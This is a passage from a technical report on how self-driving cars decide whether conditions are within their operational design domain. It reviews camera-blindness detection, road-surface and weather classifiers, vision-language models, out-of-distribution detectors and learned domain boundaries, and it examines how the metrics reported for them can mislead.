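NVIDIA's earlier work concentrated on the camera. Bajpayee introduced ClearSightNet in *DRIVE Labs*, a company blog series. The network divides each image into regions and marks a region as occluded if mud, snow or direct sun leaves no information there, or as impaired if rain, glare or fog only degrades the view. It also reports the share of the image affected. The car could use the result to refuse automation, ask the driver to clean the windscreen, or lower its confidence in what the camera detects. ClearSightNet took about a millisecond per frame on NVIDIA's Xavier vehicle computer, so one computer could check several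 cameras.

The affected share of the image is a crude measure, because a blurred patch that does little harm over the sky can hide a car in the lane ahead. Seo, Bajpayee and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Deep Neural Network Processing for Sensor Blindness Detection in Autonomous Machine Applications* by assigning importance values to different regions of the image. Their design also compares the network's blind pixels with those found by a conventional vision algorithm, which provides a check that doesn't depend on the network's training. Seo and colleagues received a US patent in November 2022, but patent examiners judge whether a design is new and inventive without testing it on a road.

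A further filing, *Sensor Visibility Estimation* (Bajpayee, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), describes a network that estimates the distance to which an image is usable, rather than only whether it is usable. It was published in May 2026 as a continuation of a 2021 filing. Bajpayee, Gupta and colleagues argue that the label "rain" is a poor basis for action, because an image taken in rain may show everything clearly within 100 metres, and a system that discards it loses information it could have used. In their design, software compares the estimated visibility distance with preset distances for different tasks. The car may then rely on a detected object if it is nearer than the applicable limit and disregard one beyond it. With visibility of 20 metres or less, the sensor data might be used only for Level 0 or Level 1.

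This reduces needless refusals, but it makes overestimating visibility the dangerous error. If fog limits the camera to 50 metres and the network returns 200, the car treats the road between 50 and 200 metres as visible. Disregarding doubtful detections does not help in that stretch, because the main danger is a vehicle the camera has not detected. The car therefore also has to limit its speed according to how far it can actually see.

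### Road surfaces and the classes that are missing

Many studies have addressed road surface classification, the task of the path surface output. Subramanian and Büker trace camera-based methods to 1998, when researchers trained a small network on 69 images of dry, wet, snowy, icy and tracked roads. It reached 52% accuracy and had the most trouble separating wet roads from icy ones. This confusion matters because an ODD may well permit wet roads and exclude icy ones.

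Reported accuracies are now mostly above 90%. Typical studies crop a patch of road from each image and assign it to one of three to six classes, usually including dry, wet and snow. The table shows a few of the studies in the review.

| Year | Images | Classes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19,000 | Six, including wet asphalt and snow | 92% accuracy |
| 2022 | 15,000 | Dry, snowy, wet or slushy | 99% accuracy |
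| 2022 | 18,835 | Dry, wet, icy | 98% accuracy |
| 2023 | About 1 million (RSCD) | 27 combinations of surface, material and unevenness | 89% accuracy for a single image |
| 2023 | 810,759 (RoadSAW and RoadSC) | 15 combinations of material, wetness and snow | F1 score of 71% |

These results can't be ranked against each other because the classes differ so much. The 99% is for three broad classes, while the 71% is for a task that includes telling damp from wet and wet from very wet. The F1 score in the last row is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a classifier's detections that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds).

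Ice, especially black ice, is absent from most of the datasets, although it causes serious accidents. Of the two largest collections, RSCD includes ice but has very unequal numbers of images per class, while RoadSAW and RoadSC have balanced classes but no ice. Subramanian and Büker warn that accuracy can mislead when classes are unequal. A classifier that labels every road dry would be 99% accurate on a test set of 9,900 dry roads and 100 icy ones.

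Researchers often report F1 scores for this reason, as *RoadFormer* (2025) does after merging the RSCD classes into dry, wet, water, snow and ice. An average over classes can still hide a weak one. For example, four classes at 98% and ice at 70% average 92%. Even perfect results on a small class are limited evidence. If a classifier recognises all of 30 independent icy scenes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

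The number of images also overstates how many different roads a dataset covers. The first release of RSCD had 370,000 images from about 240 kilometres of road, or one every 65 centimetres on average.

Range is another limitation. The RoadSAW patches lie 7.5 to 30 metres ahead of the camera, and F1 scores fall as the distance grows. At 100 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in about a second, so even a correct "icy" leaves too little time for an unhurried takeover. Classification is also harder in fog and at night, when wet roads reflect headlight beams away from the camera. In one experiment in the review, a black ice detector's average precision, a measure that combines missed detections with false ones, was 92.5% in clear weather and 54.6% in fog.

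Some of the studies publish errors for each class. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment by Chang and Walker with 1,000 images from New York State's roadside cameras. Their classifier was right on 95% of images without snow and 75% of images with snow. If 5% of images showed snow, its overall accuracy would be 94%. But for an ODD that excludes snow, the relevant figure is the 25% of snowy images that it classified as free of snow.

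### Weather classifiers on unfamiliar streets

Weather classifiers have a similar problem, and the change of camera position adds to it because most labelled weather photographs were not taken from cars. In *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026) trained four standard networks on such photographs and tested them on 1,886 street scenes in clear weather, rain, snow, fog and sand. Accuracy averaged over the classes fell from about 94% to 95% on photographs like those used in training to between 58% and 74% on the street scenes. Two of the networks recognised little more than a quarter of the snowy streets.

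Maghsoumi and colleagues then adapted the networks using unlabelled street images. A second network is trained to identify street scenes from the classifier's internal features, and the classifier's features are adjusted until the second network can no longer do so. Their version also gives the second network the predicted weather, so that it compares snowy photographs with snowy street images. Average accuracy rose to between 79% and 85%, and the share of snowy street images recognised correctly rose to at least 90%.

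The networks still recognised only 67% to 76% of rain scenes. Recognition of clear weather also suffered in two of the four networks, one of which recognised only half of the clear scenes after adaptation. A gate that permits automation only in clear weather would then refuse many times needlessly. The street-view figures are probably somewhat too high, because Maghsoumi and colleagues used the labels of the street scenes to decide when to stop training.

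Per-class accuracy doesn't give the gate's false-positive rate, because only some classification errors wrongly allow automation. Automation stays off if a rainy street is labelled "fog", but the gate wrongly allows it if the label is "clear". If the network recognises 70% of rainy scenes, anywhere from zero to 30% of them could wrongly pass, so a developer needs the full table of how often the network mistakes each class for another.

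### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image, so an engineer can add an attribute to the ODD check by describing it, without collecting and labelling thousands of new images. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 232 concepts, from types of road marking to hail, with ten hand-picked images of each.

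GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on the instructions. Given all the concepts in one list, it named the right one for 40% of the images. Using five separate prompts, each covering one field such as signs or weather, raised this to 59%, and adding step-by-step criteria to each prompt raised it to 73%. Asking first for the type of road, and then only for concepts that belong on such a road, reduced accuracy to 22%. A wrong answer about the road can remove the correct concept from the second list. The same risk exists in any gate that uses one classifier's output to decide which others to run.

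Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for an onboard detector, since a missed violation could let the system activate in unsafe conditions. They recommend using the models to check routes in advance, when people can correct mistakes. They use "false positive" to mean a needless report of a violation, which is a false negative in this report's terms.

A model can also score well by favouring "yes" or "no". Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, put yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather to six open models. PaliGemma and SmolVLM were each right 66.7% of the time. PaliGemma did about equally well whichever answer was correct, but SmolVLM was right on 86% of the questions whose answer was "no" and only 44% of those whose answer was "yes". If a gate asked such a model whether there was a hazard, the model would miss more than half of the hazards.

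Reversing the question would not reliably fix the problem. When Gangisetty and colleagues inserted a negation, five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. When they added artificial fog, rain or snow to clear scenes, the models changed their answers in only 13% to 39% of cases. These are not error rates, because some answers should stay the same, such as whether a traffic light is present. But the model that changed its answers least was also right on only 37% of questions about clear scenes, which suggests that its answers largely did not depend on the weather.

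The task is easier when the model only has to choose between a few kinds of weather. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters recognised every snowy highway scene and over 90% of the clear ones. Its troublesome mistakes were rainy scenes that it labelled clear. The six open models in the yes-or-no test were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer and larger models may well do better, but a carmaker would have to measure again how often they miss each excluded condition.

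### How attribute errors combine

Suppose that every attribute must pass and only attribute k is really violated. Let mₖ be the probability that its classifier misses the violation, and fⱼ the probability that the classifier for another attribute j raises a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the probability of a wrong admission is

P(admit) = mₖ × ∏ⱼ≠ₖ (1 − fⱼ)

The second factor is usually close to 1, so the gate misses a condition about as often as the one classifier meant to detect it. With the New York snow classifier's 25% miss rate and four other checks that each raise a false alarm 1% of the time, the gate would admit 24% of the snowy roads. Making the other four classifiers perfect would raise this to 25%, because their false alarms occasionally block a snowy road that the snow classifier missed.

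Overall accuracy barely reflects this. Suppose a system checks five attributes for each of 1,000 requests for automation, and in 20 of those requests the only problem is snow on the road. If the classifiers reject 1% of the acceptable attributes and miss the snow in 5 of the 20 cases, about 4,945 of the 5,000 verdicts are correct, or 98.9%. If the snow classifier is replaced with a line of code that always returns "no snow", the gate misses all 20 snowy roads, but accuracy only drops to 98.8%.

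Conditions can realistically violate only one attribute of the operational design domain. Maghsoumi and colleagues mention snow that stays on the road after the snowfall has ended. Visibility is good and a weather classifier correctly returns "clear", so only the surface check can prevent automation from being switched on. A blizzard gives the system more chances to detect a violation, because it also reduces visibility and hides the lane markings. But the heads in NVIDIA's 2023 filing share a trunk and a camera, so their misses are unlikely to be independent.

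Weighting the attributes can also let automation switch on outside the ODD. Suppose a carmaker gives camera blindness a weight of 0.25 and five other attributes 0.15 each, and permits automation when the total score is at least 0.8. An icy road that scores zero for surface and the maximum for everything else totals 0.85, so automation switches on even though the network has detected the ice. NVIDIA's filing does not rule out a veto for individual attributes, and a gate that enforces a written ODD needs one.

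Separate limits can also miss a dangerous combination. At 100 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² on dry asphalt stops in about 69 metres. On packed snow, at 2.5 m/s², it needs about 168 metres. An ODD that allows both packed snow and 100-metre visibility therefore needs a rule for the two together, or a lower speed.

A classifier with a fixed list of labels always outputs one of them. If its labels for road surface are dry, wet, snowy and icy, it will probably label a flooded road "wet", and if the ODD permits wet roads, the car will be allowed to drive itself into the flood. Training on more images of those four surfaces would not fix this, because flooding would still have no label.

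## Detecting images unlike the training data: the Synthia experiment and its successors

A classifier with a fixed list of labels fails on a flooded road because no label fits. Out-of-distribution detection doesn't need labels for conditions. It measures how closely each new image resembles the images used to train the car's perception software, and treats a poor match as a warning. Developers don't have to foresee floods or collect pictures of them, because the detector learns from ordinary training images. However, it produces only a single score for unfamiliarity, which doesn't show what is wrong with the scene.

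Hodge and colleagues describe two main ways inputs can differ from the training data, covariate shift and semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the same kinds of things look different, as when a model trained on daytime images runs at night. In a semantic shift, the categories themselves change, as when a new type of vehicle appears. Most research concerns new categories, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). A car that leaves its ODD because of weather or darkness mostly meets covariate shifts, so good results on the usual benchmarks are weak evidence that a detector would notice the car had left.

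### The Synthia experiment

Sämann and Gross (2023) demonstrate the mechanism with a small proof of concept in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*. They started with a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Its encoder compresses the image into a third as many numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into a map of classes. After training the network, they froze it and attached a second decoder, which they trained to reconstruct the image from the compressed numbers. Because of the compression, they expected the second decoder to learn the features of its training images and to reconstruct other images less well.

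They scored each reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. At 20 decibels the MSE is 0.01, so a typical pixel is off by about 10% of the full range. At 14 decibels it is off by about 20%.

The images came from Synthia, a collection that Ros and colleagues released in 2016. *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes it as more than 213,400 rendered pictures of a virtual city in different seasons, weather and light. Sämann and Gross trained on 2,392 images of two drives at dawn. For images inside the domain, they used 1,775 from two other drives, also at dawn. For images outside it, they used 13,921 from those same two other drives in different conditions, including winter, summer, sunset, night, fog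 and rain.

Most single images from inside the domain scored between 18 and 22 decibels and most from outside it between 13 and 20, so a score of 19 could come from either group. Sämann and Gross then averaged the score over 50 consecutive images, which removed the overlap, and reported 100% correct detection. At Synthia's five images per second, 50 images take ten seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres. They expected a higher frame rate to shorten the wait, although images taken closer together are also more alike.

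### What the 100% leaves untested

The test contained far fewer trials than images. The outside images make at most 278 separate stretches of 50, all from two virtual drives. Even if these stretches were independent, a perfect result would be compatible with a true error rate as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. Sämann and Gross also showed only that some threshold would separate the two groups. A carmaker would need a threshold fixed before the test, and they report none.

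Each stretch showed a single condition, whereas a real car drives from one condition into another. Suppose that dawn scores 20 decibels, fog scores 16 and the threshold is 18.5. When the car enters the fog, most of the 50 images in the average are still clear, so the average falls below the threshold only after 19 foggy images, or nearly four seconds. If thin fog scored 19, the average would never cross the threshold. A test with sharply separated conditions cannot reveal this kind of missed exit.

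Rendered weather is also more uniform than real weather. A program adds fog to every picture by the same rules, and the virtual camera collects no dirt. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) uses real photographs and notes that real weather varies in severity and that its effects are hard to separate from those of the scene and the way the camera recorded it. But its outside set keeps only images in which the bad weather is strong and visible, so the test leaves out mist and light drizzle.

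The Synthia boundary is artificial too. A summer day counted as outside only because the training images showed dawn. Segmentation was much worse on the outside images, so the detector found conditions that the network handled badly. But the score did not predict accuracy image by image. Among the outside images, segmentation was slightly worse where the reconstruction was better. *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception* (Lohdefink, Fehrling and colleagues, 2020) had reported good predictive power for the same kind of score, using a separate reconstruction network. A developer therefore has to check for each design whether the score predicts accuracy.

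### Distance from the training images

Other detectors compare an image's features, the numbers a network computes from it, with those of the training images instead of reconstructing the image. *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation* (Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to tell each training image from every other, which gives similar scenes similar features. It then estimated how likely a new image's features were under the distribution of the training features. On real driving images, this score distinguished novel scenes and helped predict how well a segmentation network would perform.

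A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features normally vary together:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the vector of the new image's features, μ is the vector of their averages over the training data, and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together.

Take two features, the brightness of the sky and the brightness of the road, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Bright skies usually come with bright roads, so let their correlation be 0.8. For a sky value a and a road value b, the formula becomes

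D² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

An image whose sky and road are both 2 standard deviations brighter than average has a distance of 2.1. If the sky is 2 standard deviations brighter but the road is 2 darker, the distance is 6.3. Both images are 2.8 standard deviations from the average in a straight line, but the second breaks the usual pattern of sky and road brightening together, as dark wet asphalt under a clearing sky might. A threshold of 3 would reject only the second image.

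In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) applied this distance to individual pixels. They used three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities. For each of 19 classes, they calculated the average and covariance of each network's outputs on up to a million correctly classified training pixels. They then measured how far each new pixel's output lay from the average for its predicted class, and discarded the prediction if the distance exceeded a threshold.

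They defined risk as one minus the intersection over union (the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover). Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with at least half of the pixels kept. Each table cell gives the risk before rejection, then the share of pixels without an accepted prediction once the risk is down to 15%.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet101 |
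|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 18%; 0.8% | 20%; 1.8% | 19%; 1.3% |
| KITTI-360, validation set (Karlsruhe) | 27%; 13.8% | 29%; 53.6% | 25%; 6.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 41%; 99.7% | 47%; 99.99% | 31%; 57.3% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 53%; 99.9% | 52%; 99.9% | 43%; 99.4% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 55%; 99.8% | 58%; 99.99% | 43%; 99.9% |

The networks could meet the risk limit by discarding a few pixels on images close to the training data, but they had to discard almost all pixels on the American and Israeli images. The distance still carried some information there, since the best network's risk fell from 43% to 28.6% when it kept half of the American pixels. For PSPNet, however, a stricter threshold increased the risk on several test sets because it removed correct predictions faster than wrong ones.

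These are best-case figures, because Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds on every image, over a range fitted to that image's own distances. They acknowledge that a car could not do this while driving. The datasets also differ in more than location. A2D2 comes from Germany, like most of Cityscapes, but it uses another camera and divides some classes more finely, so part of its measured risk may reflect labelling. Even after discarding a prediction, the car still has to deal with whatever is in that part of the image, and Henriksson and colleagues suggest that it proceed with caution.

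### AUROC and FPR95

A detector's results depend on its threshold, so researchers usually summarise them with two metrics. In both definitions below, "positive" means "in-distribution", and a higher score means a more familiar image.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen inside image scores higher than a randomly chosen outside image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

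FPR95 is the false-positive rate at one particular threshold t, the one that admits 95% of inside images:

P(score ≥ t | inside) = 0.95

FPR95 = P(score ≥ t | outside)

FPR95 is therefore the share of outside inputs that a gate would admit when set to admit 95% of inside inputs. The imaginary carmaker's classifier had an FPR95 of 2%. A detector that scored inputs at random would have an FPR95 of 95%.

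A gate with a high AUROC can still be useless. If 94% of inside images score higher than every outside image and the remaining 6% score lower than all of them, the AUROC is 0.94. But to admit 95% of the inside images, the carmaker must lower the threshold into that bottom 6%, where the gate also admits every outside image, so FPR95 is 100%.

Real results can be almost as lopsided. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested detectors that use features from large, pre-trained vision networks. On street scenes with artificially inserted objects, one detector had an AUROC of 0.94 but an FPR95 of 53%. If the imaginary car's gate had that false-positive rate and half of all requests came from outside the ODD, about 36% of activations would occur outside it, instead of 2.1%.

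Some studies count "out-of-distribution" as positive. FPR95 then measures needless rejections, as the share of inside images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of outside images. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to specify a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The requirement also has to name the positive class, or a supplier could meet it with a detector that does well on the wrong error rate.

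The choice of inside images also affects how detectors compare. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared a simple confidence score with GradNorm, a method that uses the network's gradients. With both detectors unchanged, the simple score's FPR95 was 27.5% worse than GradNorm's when every validation photograph counted as inside, but 16.6% better when only correctly classified photographs counted.

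### Slush, real rain and thickening fog

Detection methods tend to give excellent results when the outside images look very different from the training images, but an ODD boundary often runs between similar images. Bergman and Kulaglic (2026) tested both cases in *Uncertainty-Aware Weather-Related Road Surface Condition Classification*. They trained a classifier on real road images labelled dry, wet or snowy, then used it to try seven detection methods on slushy roads, glare and unrelated pictures.

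The method that compares each image with its nearest neighbour in the training data admitted only 0.14% of pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. At the same threshold, it admitted 95.6% of the slushy roads, slightly more than guessing would. The lowest admission rates of any method were about 85% for slush and 90% for glare. Bergman and Kulaglic trained some methods only briefly, and the classifier was right on just 74% of its test images, so a stronger system might do better. They also question whether images so close to the training data count as out-of-distribution at all. If a carmaker's ODD excludes slush, the gate has to reject slushy roads whether or not they count.

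The results for the vision networks that Keser and colleagues tested are more encouraging. Their best detector had an FPR95 of 36% in light artificial fog and zero in dense fog, and it admitted only 4% of real snow scenes. It rejected all the artificial rain scenes but admitted 35% of the real ones, so testing it only on artificial rain would have missed the problem. The artificial images showed drops on the lens, whereas the real ones showed rain only in the surroundings, which seems to be harder to detect.

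Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, measured detection at three levels of fog added to Cityscapes images. Their detector fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training features and flags images whose features have low probability under that mixture. The approximate visibilities in the table are 3 divided by the fog's attenuation coefficient per metre, which is the usual rule. The last column gives the average intersection over union of Prior2Former, one of their two segmentation networks.

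| Fog coefficient | Approximate visibility | AUROC | FPR95 | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.68 | 84% | 75.8% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.87 | 45% | 73.6% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 0.985 | 7% | 68.5% |

Schmidt and colleagues do not specify which class is positive in their FPR95. The 84% could be the share of lightly foggy images that the detector admits, or the share of clear images that it rejects to catch 95% of the foggy ones. Under either reading, the detector can barely tell light fog from clear air, with an AUROC of 0.68.

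They argue that this matters less than it seems because light fog hardly affects segmentation. That is reasonable if the detector only has to protect the segmentation network. But an ODD can exclude fog for reasons that an average over pixels does not capture, such as the distance at which the car can first detect a stationary vehicle. If the ODD requires a kilometre of visibility, all three levels are outside it. The detector is then weakest just beyond the boundary, where a car entering a fog bank first leaves its ODD.

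An alarm can become less reliable as fog thickens. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an alarm for a driving model that explains its decisions in words. The alarm went off when fog changed the explanation. It caught 76.5% of unsafe events in light fog but only 60% in heavy fog. It also needed a clear copy of each foggy scene for comparison, which a car on the road does not have.

For a gradual change, developers also need to know how long detection takes. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats the problem as finding the moment when a stream of prediction errors starts to follow a different distribution. It measures performance by the worst-case average delay between that moment and the alarm. Its method, CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a change and resets to zero when the evidence favors no change, so it doesn't need a fixed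 window of 50 images. If the distribution of errors after the change is unknown, the designer chooses the smallest shift worth detecting. However, the model assumes that the change happens at one definite moment, which isn't true of slowly thickening fog.

### Why unfamiliar does not mean outside the ODD

Suppose an ODD permits only freeways without junctions. A divided highway with crossings can look just like one for several kilometres, and the training images probably include both. A novelty detector will then correctly classify the highway as similar to its training data, even though the ODD excludes it. Other limits are invisible or barely visible in an image. A freeway looks the same on both sides of a state border, even if the carmaker has approval on only one, and a single frame barely shows whether the car is doing 60 km/h or 130.

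Developers can also accidentally train a novelty detector to accept conditions outside the ODD. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as something absent from the training data, so a condition stops being a corner case once somebody adds examples of it. If a carmaker trains its lane detection on snowy roads to make it more robust, a novelty detector fitted to the same images will learn to accept snow, although the ODD still excludes it.

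A detector can just as easily make the opposite error and block automation inside the ODD. The fog detector built by Schmidt and colleagues separated A2D2 from Cityscapes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9986. Both datasets show German roads, and an ODD for such roads could include most scenes in each. A gate that relied on this detector would block automation on nearly all the A2D2 roads. Schmidt and colleagues also point to an earlier classification that lists traffic jams as anomalies, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler work only in traffic jams. A detector built on that classification would switch those systems off in the conditions they were designed for.

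How strange an image looks is also a poor guide to how much driving performance will suffer. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), the performance of camera-based driving models fell by about 31% on average both from rural to urban scenes and from day to night. Moderate rain changes how an image looks but leaves intact most of the structure that the models use.

Better detectors would not close this gap, because even a perfect one would only establish whether an image could have come from the training data, while the limits of an ODD are set in a document. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing detectors fall short even of that. Those that use a classifier's features measure distance between features, which is not the same as being out-of-distribution, and those that use its uncertainty have a similar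 flaw. In the paper's experiments, larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

In a master's thesis on monitoring object detectors, written with Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) therefore use a separate term, "operational model scope", for what a model can handle. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the ideal monitor for that scope as one that rejects exactly the inputs the model gets wrong. This definition leads to detectors trained on a system's own errors.

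A carmaker can still use a novelty detector alongside a check of the written ODD, and have the gate block automation if either returns "outside". A map then catches the forbidden highway, and the novelty detector may catch conditions that nobody listed. Automation would be available less often, because each check adds false alarms. The gate might not stop the car at a flooded road if the water looks too much like wet asphalt, and the results for slush suggest that a shallow flood could go undetected.

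## Learning the domain boundary from a perception system's own errors

Perception software can correctly interpret some unfamiliar images, so developers can model its errors directly instead of measuring familiarity. They record the conditions in which each image was taken and whether the software got it right, then train a model to predict from the conditions alone where the software works.

Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a written ODD cannot supply this boundary, because it divides the world as people see it, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers. Engineers write limits on fog and rain partly because people find them difficult, but the network may have trouble with other conditions. In their example, an object detector classified street art on a building as a bus, which no weather limit would have prevented. They propose examining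 the trained model to find out where it works and refining the ODD to match, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

### Fuzzy rules from street images

Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024), in *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, took a similar approach with a lane-change assistant. They trained a "behaviour oracle", a model that predicts whether the feature will meet its requirements in given conditions. Their oracle uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can belong to a category to some degree. It produces human-readable rules, which engineers can turn into conditional ODD statements and revise after the cars are on the road. They reported a 55% improvement in scalability, which let the assistant operate in a broader ODD.

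In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) applied fuzzy rules to the widely used object detector YOLOv5, using street scenes from BDD100K. They described each image with eight values. Human annotators supplied the weather, type of scene and time of day. Software computed brightness, clearness and contrast from the image, along with two yes-or-no flags for blur and low contrast. They ran the detector on every image and recorded a 1 if it missed an object and a 0 if it did not.

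The learning algorithm takes these records one at a time. It adds each record to the nearest "data cloud", a group of similar conditions, or starts a new cloud if none is near enough. Every cloud has a prototype p, the average of its members. The degree to which new conditions o belong to the cloud is

μ(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

where σ measures how widely the members are spread. Conditions identical to the prototype belong to degree 1, those at a distance of σ to degree 0.5 and those at 3σ to degree 0.1. The algorithm also fits a formula to each cloud that predicts the 0 or 1 from the eight values. A complete rule therefore has the form "if conditions resemble this prototype, predict errors with this formula".

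The algorithm formed ten clouds from 6,127 images, and two of them predicted errors. The prototype of one is a city street on a clear night with a brightness of 18.167, a contrast of 2.18 and a clearness of 0.12. Salvi and colleagues turned it into an exclusion in the ODD, so the car must not use the detector on city streets on clear nights when the image is close to those values. Other clear nights in the city stay inside the ODD. The second exclusion covers some overcast streets in daytime.

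An engineer can read such a rule and dispute it. They might question the word "about", for instance, because the published specification gives only the three numbers and μ never falls to zero, so somebody has to decide how much resemblance is enough. The paper's example of a training record has the same three numbers and is labelled "highway" and "daytime", although the overcast daytime prototype is six times as bright. That may be only a slip in the paper, but a wrong label in the data would pass into the rules.

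Readable rules can also expose a boundary that makes no sense. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, refined the ODD of an automated valet parking system by training a decision tree, which splits data at one threshold after another, on simulated drives. One of its rules puts the car outside the ODD above 43.79 km/h. Another, for the same light and fog, puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. In heavier rain at that speed, the car is inside when the fog value, measured as visibility in metres, is up to 2,615 and outside when it is higher, so the tree excludes the clearer air. The tree probably fitted chance patterns in the simulated drives, and a neural network could have learned the same boundary without anyone noticing.

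### How many errors the rules catch

Salvi and colleagues also tested the fuzzy rules as a monitor that accepts or rejects each image, and compared them with other classifiers trained on the same records. As in the landing experiment, they count an image as a false negative if the monitor accepted it although the detector had erred. For a gate, this would be a false positive. They give each result as a share of all images. The table shows them as rates, first for any missed object and then for hazardous misses, in which the detector misses a stopped car ahead.

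| Monitor | Images with a missed object: wrongly accepted | Images without one: needlessly rejected | Images with a hazardous miss: wrongly accepted | Images without one: needlessly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49% | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes (simple probability model) | 61% | 40% | 62% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 53% | 35% | 77% | 40% |
| Neural network | 93% | 9% | 15% | 77% |
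| Fuzzy rules | 96% | 2% | 100% | 3% |

The fuzzy monitor would rarely annoy a driver, but it accepted 96% of the images with a missed object and every image with a hazardous miss. The neural network caught most of the hazardous misses only by rejecting about three-quarters of the other images. The decision tree did no better than chance on either task.

These comparisons are rough because the hazardous shares correspond to only about a dozen images. Salvi and colleagues also apparently did not score all the monitors on the same images, since the share of images with a missed object ranges from 40% to 47% when it should be the same for every monitor.

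Salvi and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than its rivals did. They attribute its low measured gain to the ODD, which had already excluded the unreliable conditions and left little to improve. That is plausible for hazardous misses, which affected about 0.5% of the images. It does not explain the other result, because the detector still missed something in about 41% of the images. Eight broad values probably cannot predict which images the detector will fail on, since it may miss a car because the car is small, distant or half hidden.

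Their safety calculation assumes a stopped car every 500 metres and an error rate of about 23% per frame inside the learned ODD, and it counts every miss as a crash. At 40 km/h the car meets 80 stopped cars an hour, which gives an upper bound of about 18 crashes an hour. This bound is deliberately harsh, because a crash would take 14 misses in a row. The tracking software loses the stopped car after nine, and a collision becomes unavoidable after five more. If misses were independent, 14 in a row would have a probability of about one in 770 million. But successive frames of the same dark street are far from independent, so the true risk could lie almost anywhere between the two figures.

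### Where a Mobileye camera loses the lane lines

A field study can measure the road instead of relying on annotators' labels. *Interaction of road, traffic and environment in the operational design domain* (Ghaderi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) examined Mobileye 6.0, a camera-based lane support system that rates the quality of its own lane detection. The study covered six combinations of light and weather on 9,351 sections of two-lane rural road. The sections varied widely in curvature, cross section and retroreflectivity (how much of the headlights' light the markings reflect back towards the driver).

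Ghaderi and colleagues compared several statistical and machine-learning models that classify detection quality from these conditions. The best was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it. It was right 81% of the time. As with the road surface classifiers, overall accuracy does not show how many poor sections a gate would wrongly accept.

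Poor detection was the rarer outcome, so they balanced the training data with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones. This helps a model learn a rare class but raises its base rate in the training data, so a developer would have to correct the model's scores before using them as probabilities.

Worn markings with low retroreflectivity, rain, darkness, narrow lanes and sharp curves contributed most to poor detection. *Experimental analysis of road characteristics impact* (Cafiso, Ghaderi and Pappalardo, 2024) had already identified curvature and driving speed as significant for the system's faults. To get closer to causes, Ghaderi and colleagues then used double machine learning, which removes the part of each relationship that the other measured variables can predict. Higher speed was still associated with better detection. This relationship is unsuitable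 for a gate, because the car could then enter its ODD by accelerating. It may remain because people tend to drive faster on straight, well-kept roads, and the adjustment covers only measured road features.

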